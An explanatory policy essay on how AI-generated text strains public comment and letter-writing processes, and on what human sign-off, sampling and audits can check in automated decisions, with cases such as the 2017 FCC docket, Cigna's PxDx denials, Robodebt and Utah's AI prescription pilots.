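Before a government adopts a regulation or approves a large building project, it often has to ask the public for comments. People also write to their elected representatives. These comments and letters bring up facts and objections that officials have missed, such as the cost of a rule to small farms. They also show officials what the public wants.

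US federal law is mainly concerned with the facts and objections that comments raise. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and then publishes a final rule with an explanation. Courts require the agency to show that it has considered and answered any comment that raises a significant issue, according to *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. The law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive (Marcum and Paine, *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, 2026). Many members of the public nevertheless see commenting as a vote, while regulators tend to value comments only for technical information (Federalist Society, *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*).

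Easily produced AI text undermines comments more as a measure of public opinion than as a source of facts. An objection has the same merit whether one person or 10,000 people send it, so extra copies only make other points harder to find. But a count of supporters is useful only if each comment comes from a different person who holds that view. AI can also fill comments with invented studies. Staff can check whether a study exists, but they cannot tell from the text alone whether 5,000 differently worded letters come from 5,000 people.

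### The 2017 net neutrality docket

Five years before ChatGPT, fake comments overwhelmed a consultation by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC was planning to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. The docket, the public file for the proposal, received more than 22 million comments. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports the state attorney general's finding that nearly 18 million of them were fake. They came from three sources:

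- Broadband for America, an industry group, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments in favour of the repeal.
- A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million against it.
- A source that investigators could not identify submitted another 1.6 million against it.

The industry group hired six companies to collect comments by offering prizes such as gift cards. The companies instead made up responses and attached real people's names without their consent, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). One copied personal details from a data breach. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, but three of the six hired companies agreed to pay $4.4 million. Internal documents show that the campaign wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual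 cover" for the repeal, so its organisers evidently thought the number of comments mattered politically, whatever the law required.

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner write in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that only 6% of the comments were unique and that seven texts made up 38% of the total. They argue that this repetition made the manipulation easy to detect. It did make an organised campaign easy to detect, but honest campaigns also ask thousands of supporters to send the same letter. Proving fraud took an official investigation, which reported in 2021, long after the repeal.

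An LLM could now word every comment differently, but a campaign would still have to get the names of real people some other way. The industry campaign spent about 49 cents per comment in total, including the cost of obtaining names. LLMs therefore make such a campaign much harder to spot, but perhaps not much cheaper.

### Inflated comment counts on Regulations.gov

The FCC runs its own comment system, while most federal agencies use Regulations.gov. Marcum and Paine calculate that agencies published an average of 46,000 comments a year there from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. Only the last three years of that period came after ChatGPT's release, so AI cannot explain most of the long-term growth. A few controversial proposals attract huge organised responses, and this is happening more often.

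The comment totals on Regulations.gov can also be badly wrong. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment could enter the number of people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on a proposal with 310 comments, and the next day the site showed more than a million. Journalists reported 500,000 comments on a plan to change the rules for federal grants, but the agency has posted only 164,654.

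The website's operator has removed the question from the form but has not corrected the old totals. A maintenance order for one aircraft model still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad can think of no explanation except that somebody inflated the number received, though they cannot prove it.

Agencies sometimes have a legitimate reason to post far fewer comments than they receive. The Environmental Protection Agency posts one representative letter for thousands of identical ones, which shortens the docket without losing any information. Grouping letters this way becomes harder when an LLM words each one differently.

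### The campaign against California's gas-appliance rules

In June 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in the Los Angeles area, voted on fees for gas water heaters and furnaces. Newsday reports that it had received more than 30,000 written comments. More than 20,000 came from a campaign run through CiviClick, which calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to KFI AM 640's *Bill Handel* (2026).

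Staff became suspicious and asked 172 of the commenters whether they had written their comments. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the comments sent in their names, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group, reached four more people, who also denied sending anything. CiviClick denies sending emails without consent or using AI to fabricate messages. It says it uses software to ask real people questions, such as how a tax would affect their budget, and to write a personal email from their answers.

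Sending a comment without the permission of the person named on it is much more serious than using AI to write one. The replies are evidence that someone sent at least a few comments without permission, but there are too few replies to tell how many. Even if the five people who answered staff were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised comments could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. To estimate it to within ten percentage points, staff would need about 100 replies, which would mean contacting about 3,300 people at the same response rate. Those who reply might still differ from those who don't.

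It is also unclear whether the campaign changed the result. The board rejected the fees by 7 votes to 5 after the US attorney in Los Angeles threatened a legal challenge (Los Angeles Times' *SoCal air regulators vote to relax rules* (2025)). Members cited the cost to property owners and manufacturers and the capacity of the electric grid, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*. The vote was close enough for the comments to have mattered, but the board had strong reasons to reject the fees without them. In March 2026, California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate (CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026)). Officials in Ohio and elsewhere have also received many seemingly fake comments opposing renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With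 Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

### Consultations in Japan, Germany, Britain and Australia

Three consultations in the dataset that Schmitz and colleagues compiled drew more comments and more complex ones, and officials handled them differently.

In Japan, authorities blocked some submissions on the national energy plan by internet address and dismissed others in batches. Blocking an address can stop one computer from sending thousands of comments, but it may also block other people in the same office or university who share that address. A determined campaign can also use many addresses.

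German authorities dismissed comments on environmental impact assessments in batches. Giving one answer to an argument that thousands of people repeat is reasonable and saves a lot of time. But batch dismissal could miss a relevant detail, such as a rare bird nesting on the site, if a resident's AI-written letter mentions it after three pages of standard arguments. Schmitz and colleagues did not measure how well batch dismissal or the other responses in their dataset worked.

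In the UK, officials have used AI to analyse the sentiment of comments on local plans, which guide where new homes can go. Sentiment analysis estimates how many people are for or against something. This count is the part of a consultation that mass-produced AI text makes least reliable, and it leaves out people's reasons.

A surge in submissions need not involve deception, as the City of Sydney found. Until May 2026, the most it had received on a development application was 800. Then the operator of a go-kart track at risk of losing its lease appealed for help on social media, and supporters sent 3,682 with help from AI, as RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* recounts. The operator boasted that council staff would need 45 days to read all 345,000 words. The submissions averaged 94 words, and reading them all at 250 words a minute would take about 23 hours. Recording and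 answering them would add to that, but many presumably made the same few points.

### Letters to lawmakers

Politicians care how many letters they receive. A representative who receives 500 letters about a hospital closure learns that voters are worried, even if none contains a new fact. Letters used to show how strongly people felt because they took effort to write, and AI weakens that signal, as it did for cover letters.

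In 2020, Kreps and Kriner used GPT-3, an early LLM, to test whether politicians' offices could spot AI-written mail. As they describe in their Brookings article, students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control, health care and taxes, and GPT-3 produced new letters from these examples. The researchers then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators.

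Overall, lawmakers replied to AI-written emails only about two percentage points less often than to human-written ones. Reply rates were almost identical for gun control and health care. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, AI-written emails got fewer replies, with gaps of up to about four points. GPT-3 made some obvious mistakes, such as describing "Rebecca Johnson" as a "single father". Current models rarely make such mistakes, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

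A reply is weak evidence that an office believed a letter, since staff may answer almost anything politely. The experiment also did not test whether the letters influenced legislators' votes. But it does show that offices could not reliably screen out AI-written mail, even when the models were poor.

Bill drafting offers better evidence on current workloads. RadicalxChange, a group that promotes new tools for democratic participation, reports that requests to the US House of Representatives' drafting office rose 72% in the first 60 days of the current Congress. The office's lawyers say correcting AI-drafted text from members' staff takes longer than drafting a bill from scratch. RadicalxChange expects constituents' mail to increase too, but gives no figures for it.

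Legislators' offices can also use AI to reply. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes two experiments from 2023 in which people trusted personalised replies written with AI more than standard form letters. Using AI this way might help an office with a backlog, but a better-written reply doesn't mean the legislator has considered the letter.

### Grouping similar comments with software

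A proposed US environmental rule received 1.1 million comments in 2020, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government. One person spending a minute on each comment would need about nine working years to read them all. Agencies therefore use de-duplication software, which groups identical or nearly identical comments so staff can answer them together. The software company Texifter notes that the Administrative Conference of the United States has advised since 2011 that the law does not require a person to read every copy.

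LLMs can extend this to comments that make the same argument in different words. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses a generative AI tool to judge whether a commenter supports or opposes a rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI to sort comments by topic and sentiment (Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*). Sorting by topic is more useful than sorting by sentiment, because an agency has to respond to the arguments commenters make, not to the number of commenters on each side.

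The main risk is that the software puts a comment with an important new point into a large group of ordinary ones. Suppose one group has 5,000 comments and staff read 300 at random. If the software missed a new point, staff have about a 95% chance of seeing it when 50 comments make it, but only a 6% chance when one does. Reading a sample is therefore a good way to catch common mistakes but a poor way to find a comment from a single engineer who has found a flaw in the rule. Software that looks for unusual content within each group would help more than a larger sample.

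Agencies also have to defend their methods in court. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Skerry argues that an agency may have to explain how it instructed an AI tool and how staff checked the results. Public Citizen opposes any use of AI by agencies in rulemaking, but records of those instructions and checks would be just as useful to an agency that wanted to use AI well.

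### Anonymity and help for people who write poorly

Identity checks would make a count of supporters more meaningful because they could stop one person from posing as thousands. They would also have caught the comments that companies sent in other people's names in 2017. A CAPTCHA is not enough because, as Schmitz and colleagues note, these tests no longer reliably distinguish people from software.

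US agencies must accept anonymous comments, for good reason. A nurse who knows that her hospital falsifies safety records might say so only if her employer can't find out who wrote the comment. An agency could verify identities without publishing names, but the nurse would then have to trust it to keep hers secret. It would be safer to require verification only from people who want to be counted in a tally of support. The agency would still read every comment for facts, including anonymous ones, since staff can check a claim about falsified records without knowing who made it.

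Identity checks can show that a real person submitted a comment, but not that the person wrote it or feels strongly about it. The go-kart track's supporters could presumably have passed such a check.

Rules against AI-written comments could also shut out people who struggle to write. A truck driver who writes English badly may know exactly why a proposed safety rule won't work at a loading dock, and an LLM can turn the driver's rough notes into a clear comment. Before ChatGPT was released, ACUS recommended flagging computer-generated comments or storing them separately. If agencies applied that advice to everything an LLM had written, they might set aside the driver's comment and keep a lobbyist's polished letter. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, suggests a narrower power to disregard comments that bots submit fraudulently. This is a better rule because it targets deception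 and leaves people free to get help with writing.

AI can improve the grammar in a driver's comment, but the driver has to supply the facts about what happens at the loading dock. Agencies can draw out such details by asking specific questions, such as what a rule would cost people and how they know. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) already recommends telling the public which kinds of comment are most useful.

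### Random samples and AI-supported deliberation

Officials who want to know what the public thinks can ask a random sample instead of counting whoever writes in. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on polls and town meetings, though a town meeting also attracts mainly people with strong views. For a simple random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

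where p is the share who hold a view. If opinion is evenly split, a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of about 3 percentage points. No such calculation is possible for 20,000 comments from people who chose to write, because nobody knows how they differ from everyone else.

For a citizen panel, organisers choose perhaps 100 people by lot, often adjusting for age, sex and region, and the members hear evidence and discuss it before they make recommendations. A campaign cannot get onto the panel by sending more letters, although it can still influence what members have read. With 100 members, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and it is hard to correct for the people who decline the invitation. Panels can replace a count of comments, but they cannot replace an open call for evidence because they are poor at finding facts that few people know. If one person in 10,000 knows about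 a flaw in a plan, a panel of 100 has only about a 1% chance of including someone who does.

AI-supported deliberation is meant to help organisers learn more from large numbers of participants. RadicalxChange favours "bridging" software, which looks for positions shared by people who usually disagree. A simple version groups participants by how they vote on many statements, then scores each position by multiplying together the shares of each group that support it. In this made-up example, a town is deciding on a wind farm.

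| Position | Group A (10,000 people) | Group B (500 people) | Total supporters | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the project | 95% | 10% | 9,550 | 0.095 |
| Approve with conditions | 60% | 60% | 6,300 | 0.36 |

Rejection has more supporters, but approval with conditions has the higher score. If a campaign added 10,000 fake members to group A, all in favour of rejection, the score for rejection would barely rise, to about 0.098.

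Infiltrating the small group would work much better. Suppose 250 fake participants voted like group B on everything else but supported rejection. Support for rejection in that group would rise to 40%, and rejection's score would rise to 0.38, enough to win. RadicalxChange acknowledges that a campaign could fake diverse opinions and relies on checking where submissions come from to catch this. Bridging therefore makes sheer numbers less useful, but it still needs some way to verify participants.

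The method also favours compromise, which is not always appropriate. A demand supported by 95% of group B and 10% of group A would score only 0.095, even if the wind farm affected group B far more. A US agency, however, must answer a significant objection no matter how few people support it.

RadicalxChange says that software for summarising public opinion has been tested, and cites projects in Taiwan, Japan, California and Bowling Green, Kentucky. It gives no figures on how accurate the summaries were or whether they led officials to make better decisions. It has proposed a trial in five to ten congressional offices that would measure the accuracy of the summaries and the staff time saved. The results would be a better basis for wider use.

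### Rules drafted by AI

Agencies can also produce text faster than the public can check it. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and a proposal could be ready for White House review in 30 days. Writing a complex regulation normally takes months or years. Zerzan also said the department wanted "good enough" rules and was "flooding the zone".

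The Treasury has also reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). These are mostly plans, and some federal technology officials dismissed the Transportation Department's claims as posturing. But a staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule.

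In early tests, AI models wrote poor drafts of regulations. AEI's *AI Generated Regulation Not Ready for Prime Time Yet* (2025) describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a final rule from a proposal and all the comments on it. Models have improved greatly since then, but people still need to check their drafts. The Transportation Department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since the start of 2025.

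People outside the agency also have to check the draft. Suppose a road safety charity has three analysts, and each needs two weeks to examine a proposal and write a useful comment. Together they can answer about 75 proposals a year. If a department went from 60 proposals a year to 150, the charity could not answer half of them. AI could help the analysts work faster, but they would still have to verify the department's cost estimates and crash data. Large companies can hire more specialists, so faster rulemaking would probably increase their advantage over small groups.

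The law provides some protection, because an agency must consider comments and may not fully make up its mind in advance (Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*). Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes an extreme case in which an LLM chooses a rule, justifies it and rebuts the public's objections while officials barely look at the result. The agency would publish an answer to every significant comment without any official having considered whether the objections were right. Former federal officials told Lee that courts may overturn rules made with AI. But a court case takes time, and someone first has to notice the mistake.

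## Automated decisions: what human sign-off can check

A department that drafts 150 regulations a year with AI could still have an official read every one, but insurers, benefits agencies and online platforms make millions of automated decisions, and many take effect immediately. A common safeguard is human sign-off, a rule that a person must approve an automated decision before or after it takes effect. The protection this gives depends largely on how long that person spends on each case.

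The number of full-time reviewers an organisation needs is

N × t / H

where N is the number of decisions a year, t is the time spent on each in hours, and H is the number of hours a reviewer works in a year, here about 1,667. A million decisions a year require the following.

| Time per decision | Hours of review | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 83,333 | 50 |
| 1 minute | 16,667 | 10 |
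| 10 seconds | 2,778 | 1.7 |
| 1.2 seconds | 333 | 0.2 |

One person could approve the whole year's decisions in about two months at 1.2 seconds each, but nobody can read a file that fast. The organisation controls N, so it could also slow its software to the pace of its reviewers.

### Cigna's bulk denials

The figure of 1.2 seconds comes from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. In March 2023, ProPublica described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", in which software compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each illness. The software sent mismatches to a company doctor, who rejected them in batches with an electronic signature. Former employees said the doctors did not open the patients' files.

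Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 100 hours of work. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or 90 doctors working full-time for those two months. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings. Patients may still have to pay the bill when a claim is denied, but Cigna said the system does not deny anyone care, because the reviews happen after treatment.

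PxDx is more than a decade old and much simpler than an LLM, but it removed a cost that had protected patients. An ordinary review by a nurse and then a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without checking them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. At $200 an hour, 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time costs about seven cents, while a $200 review of each claim would have cost more than the average denial saved. A serious requirement for individual review would therefore have made many of these denials unprofitable.

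Patients can appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records did not show an earlier deficiency. He won seven months after the test, when an independent reviewer ruled that it had been necessary.

If people appeal 5% of 300,000 denials, the other 285,000 are never reviewed again. ProPublica reported on a 2023 letter to Cigna in which Congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers noted that about 80% of appeals succeeded for one group of its denials. These were refusals to approve treatment in advance, outside Cigna's commercial plans, so the figure may not apply to PxDx. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, so a high success rate doesn't show how many of the other denials were wrong, though it is a good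 reason to examine them.

### Lawsuits and state laws since 2023

Patients sued Cigna in 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that a federal judge in California let some claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty proceed because Cigna requires a doctor to evaluate whether care is necessary. The judge dismissed the claims for the unpaid benefits. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

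No court has yet decided whether approving denials in batches counts as a doctor's review. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in which both sides asked for more time. At the time, the trial was scheduled for November 2027, more than five years after the denials that ProPublica examined.

Some states have changed the law in the meantime. Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has required a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to make any decision that care is not medically necessary. Insurers may use AI, but it must take account of the patient's own medical history. Arizona requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement. These laws forbid what former employees say happened at Cigna, but they set no minimum time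 per case. A regulator could look for violations by dividing each doctor's working hours by the number of denials they signed. State insurance laws generally don't cover plans in which an employer pays the claims itself and hires an insurer only to administer them.

### Medicare's AI pilot

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, began testing AI-assisted reviews in six states in January 2026. The pilot, called WISeR, requires doctors to request approval before providing any of 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* notes that traditional Medicare rarely requires this step, known as prior authorisation, while the private insurers in Medicare Advantage use it widely and have faced lawsuits over denials based on AI.

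Private contractors use AI to review the requests, and a human clinician must review every denial. The contractors earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*). They lose their payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

That penalty is weak if few patients appeal. For a wrongly denied request, a contractor can expect to earn

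s × V × (1 − a × r)

where V is the cost of the treatment, s is the contractor's share, a is the chance that the patient appeals and r is the chance that the appeal succeeds. If 5% appealed, as Cigna expected for its much smaller bills, and every appeal succeeded, the contractor would keep 95% of its pay for wrong denials. Medicare also cuts the pay of contractors with low quality scores, but only by 5–10%, according to records that EFF, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the government. Even with a 10% cut, the contractor would keep over 85%. Patients who need an operation may appeal more often than people with a $350 bill, which would strengthen the penalty.

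Two contractors denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. High denial rates do not prove error, because Medicare chose services that it considers prone to waste and fraud. Figures from Texas suggest that human review matters. There, 62% of requests were approved initially and 84% after human review, according to a *Washington Post* analysis cited by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine. Reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that had not passed at first. They may have corrected the software's mistakes, or doctors may have supplied missing paperwork.

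Delays have been the clearest failure so far. Contractors were supposed to answer within three days, but one request waited 83 days. In February the New Jersey contractor had 459 cases without a decision letter, and the Arizona contractor had sent no letters at all. Hospitals in Washington State told their trade association that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) quotes a description of the pilot as "horrendous". Hanson notes that the government's letters to contractors don't establish that patients lost necessary care, though doctors have reported patients waiting in pain.

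A month before the launch, the Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, warned that its software was unfinished and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Automatic approval is a sensible default when review capacity is lacking, because the patient still gets treated and Medicare pays for any mistake. It would not have helped the Ohio doctors who later reported waiting weeks for any answer.

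Medicare noticed the problems and demanded corrections from four of the six contractors within three months. It acted faster than the courts did in overseeing Cigna, partly because it could withhold the contractors' pay.

### Robodebt: one wrong rule, hundreds of thousands of debts

Checking individual decisions may not reveal that the rule behind them is wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how much harm this can do. The government used it to find people it had overpaid in benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but tax office records showed only income over a longer period, often a year. Robodebt divided that income equally among the fortnights and treated the result as evidence of what the person had earned in each.

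Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly claimed A$500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging their income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the person appears to have been entitled to nothing and to owe A$6,500, when they actually owe nothing.

Officials had previously treated such a mismatch as a reason to investigate and often asked employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

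An official who signed each notice might not have caught the error, because the software did the division correctly. Only fortnightly pay records could show that the result was wrong. Checking a few hundred cases against those records would probably have exposed the problem in the first months.

The number of wrong decisions that a faulty rule produces is

decisions per week × share that are wrong × weeks until someone stops it

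If a rule issued 5,000 debts a week and 40% were wrong (both figures are made up), it would produce 24,000 wrong debts in 12 weeks and 278,000 in 139 weeks. If people appealed 5% of those 278,000 debts and won every appeal, about 264,000 wrong debts would remain.

The delay in this example is realistic. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so other recipients could not rely on his reasoning. Officials kept raising debts from averaging alone until November 2019, 32 months after the ruling. Appeals would have worked much better if a successful challenge to the method had automatically triggered a review of every debt based on it.

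### How well people catch machine errors

Even with enough time and information, reviewers may defer to the machine, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison does not show how well the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

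Jabbour and colleagues included that comparison in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They showed 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure and asked for a diagnosis. Accuracy was 73% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with predictions from an ordinary AI model but fell by 11.3 points with a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to diagnose pneumonia in the very old. When clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction, the biased model still reduced accuracy by 9.1 points. Clinicians did better without any prediction than with a biased one, so they could have spotted many of the errors.

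Errors also become harder to catch as they become rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers of automated decisions behave the same way, they will miss a larger share of the errors as the software improves, though the total number of missed errors may still fall.

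Other studies are more encouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments with 2,854 people in the Netherlands, including 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. They therefore showed no special trust in algorithms, though they may have trusted both kinds of advice too much.

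De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a fault in a Pennsylvania county's software that had produced wrong risk scores for some reports of child neglect or abuse. The staff who decided which reports to investigate were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They had other information about each family, whereas Cigna's doctors reportedly saw almost none about the patient.

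An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors among the real cases, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. If reviewers catch 120 of 200 planted errors, their detection rate is 60%. If they also find 30 real errors, the cases probably contain about 50. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

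### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

The EU has written some of these findings into law. Article 14 of its AI Act, which has yet to take effect, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that public authorities use to grant or reclaim essential benefits. It is separate from the Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. The maker of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate:

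- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse a decision
- stop the system safely

Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A doctor who faces a penalty for rejecting the software's recommendations would lack the authority the Act requires.

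Article 14 sets no minimum time per case, and it does not require a person to review every decision or anyone to show that overseers catch errors. Telling people about automation bias may not be enough to overcome it. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. If each independently catches 60% of errors, together they catch 84%. The gain is smaller if the same pictures tend to mislead both.

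The Act might not have covered either Cigna's list or Robodebt. Its recitals exclude software that only applies rules written entirely by people, and its high-risk category for health insurance covers risk assessment and pricing but doesn't mention claims. Simple rules can do as much damage as AI, so a law on automated decisions would protect people better if it applied to both.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

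Utah is trying a form of oversight that begins with sign-off and ends with sampling. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which an AI system from a company called Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI chooses from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages:

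1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Physicians review the decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient.
3. Physicians check a weekly sample.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months from launch and states that it is not an endorsement. It lets patients who are physically harmed seek compensation under any law it does not waive, which gives the company another reason to prevent mistakes.

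An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI system from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a stricter rule, under which physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%.

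In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. The board urged the state to suspend the pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* recounts. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The state's AI office says comparisons with physicians' decisions have found nothing worse than "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients. The strength of that evidence depends on how many cases the physicians checked.

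### What a random sample can prove

If a fraction p of all decisions are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate that would still produce such a clean sample at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a reasonably large sample of n decisions contains no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

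| Cases checked without finding an error | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 4,000 | 0.075% |

Even if Nolla made no mistakes with its first 100 patients, its true error rate could still be nearly one wrong prescription in 33. That upper limit is reliable only if later patients resemble the first 100, and the first people to try an AI prescription may be younger or healthier.

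The rule applies separately to each group of patients. If only ten of Doctronic's first 250 patients took a particular kind of drug, finding no errors among them would show only that the error rate for that kind of drug is below 26%. The stricter version of Doctronic's rule, with 250 checks per drug class, is therefore much more informative.

The reviewer must also notice the errors. If physicians catch only half of them, the limit doubles, to about 6% for 100 cases. Having physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice would take longer but reduce automation bias.

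Sampling can still be a much better use of reviewers' time than rapid sign-off. Approving a million decisions at 1.2 seconds each takes 333 hours, which is enough time to read 4,000 random files for five minutes each. If 80 of the 4,000 decisions turned out to be wrong, the organisation could estimate that about 2% of all its decisions were wrong, affecting some 20,000 people, with a margin of error of about 4,300. It would then have good reason to stop and correct the rule. But reviewers would have found only 80 of those people, so the others would still need an appeal or a wider review. For decisions that can do serious harm, such as refusing an operation, it makes sense to keep reviewing every denial individually and sample only the approvals.

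A random sample can miss rare, severe harm. If one prescription in 10,000 causes a dangerous reaction, a review of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including one. Among 100,000 patients, about ten would be harmed. Physicians could instead check every patient in a high-risk group, such as pregnant patients. They could also follow up with patients later, since a prescription that looks reasonable when it is written can still cause harm.

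Checking a sample can also be slow to reveal a change in the error rate. Suppose physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and a software update raises the error rate to 5%. They would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one error in the first week and an 87% chance within two weeks. If Nolla issued 2,000 prescriptions a week, about 200 patients would have received a wrong one by the end of the second week. Returning to full review after every major update would catch such a change earlier.

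### The EU's database of moderation decisions

Online platforms make far more decisions than any insurer. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to explain to users why they removed or restricted a post. Since September 2023, large platforms have also had to send each explanation, without personal data, to a public database. Each entry gives the kind of restriction, the legal or contractual reason for it, and whether software found the content or made the decision.

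*The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) analysed all 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. Reading each for one minute would have taken about 3,500 working years. Software can instead search the entries for patterns, such as a sudden doubling in one platform's automated video removals, and a regulator can then ask the platform to explain. The researchers also compared the entries with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of them at X, that nobody would have noticed by checking individual posts.

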